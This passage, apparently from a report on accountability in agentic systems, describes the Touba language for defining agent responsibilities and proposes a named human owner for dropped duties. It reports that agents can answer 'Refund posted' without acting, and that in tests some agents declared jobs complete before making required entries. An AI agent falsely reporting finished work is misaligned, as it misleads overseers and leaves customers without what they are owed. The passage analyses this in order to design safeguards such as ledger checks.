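The third proposal is a programming language called Touba, described in *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* (Lo, Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, October 2026). A developer writes each agent's responsibility as a sentence, such as "Register the supplied invoice ID," and lists the agent's tools and permitted callers separately. One agent can hand work to another if each names the other in its definition. Nothing compares the sentence with the tools, so an agent responsible for posting refunds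 can be given a refund to post without having a tool to post it. The agent's reply only has to be of the right type, so if that type is text, it can reply "Refund posted" without having posted the refund.

Touba is stricter when an agent tries to act. In one test, a person approved a journal entry, but the developers had left out the permission to write to the journal. The run ended with an error naming the missing permission, and the journal stayed empty. In another, the developers gave a password to the coordinating agent instead of the specialist that needed it, and the run again failed before the tool started. Neither the person's approval nor the coordinator's access made up for what the acting agent lacked. Both failures were visible, which is an advantage over the billing clerk's draft. But a refusal ends the run, and no rule passes the duty to anyone else.

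Touba also has a rule for tool calls made while no agent is active. It records a structural owner, which is the part of the program that issued the call, instead of inventing an agent to attribute it to. This rule doesn't settle who holds an abandoned duty, because it assigns owners only to calls. If nobody tries to post the refund, there is no call to assign an owner to.

In tests on seven business tasks, 24 of Touba's 490 runs failed. Its permission checks blocked nothing in any of these runs, so the agents stayed within their boundaries. In some of the failures, an agent declared the job complete before making a required dispatch or follow-up entry, and a separate check of the stored records revealed the omission. Lo and colleagues, who are developing Touba, distinguish following the permission rules from fulfilling the responsibility, and they leave legal accountability to the organisation.

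### Naming someone to hold the duty

The billing company could add its own rule that a named person is responsible for each kind of duty whenever no agent is. That person is responsible for the refund at the start. A capable agent takes it over by accepting it, and it returns to the person if the agent refuses, loses a permission or runs out of time. The person must be able to post refunds or change the permissions. Otherwise they become another crumple zone, blamed for a failure they had no power to prevent.

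This should keep the work within one person's capacity, because only the exceptions come back. With hundreds of exceptions, the person might start approving fixes without reading them, which Tomašev and colleagues describe as alarm fatigue. Duties that agents falsely report as done never come back, so to find them the person also needs a regular list of approved corrections that have no matching credit in the ledger.
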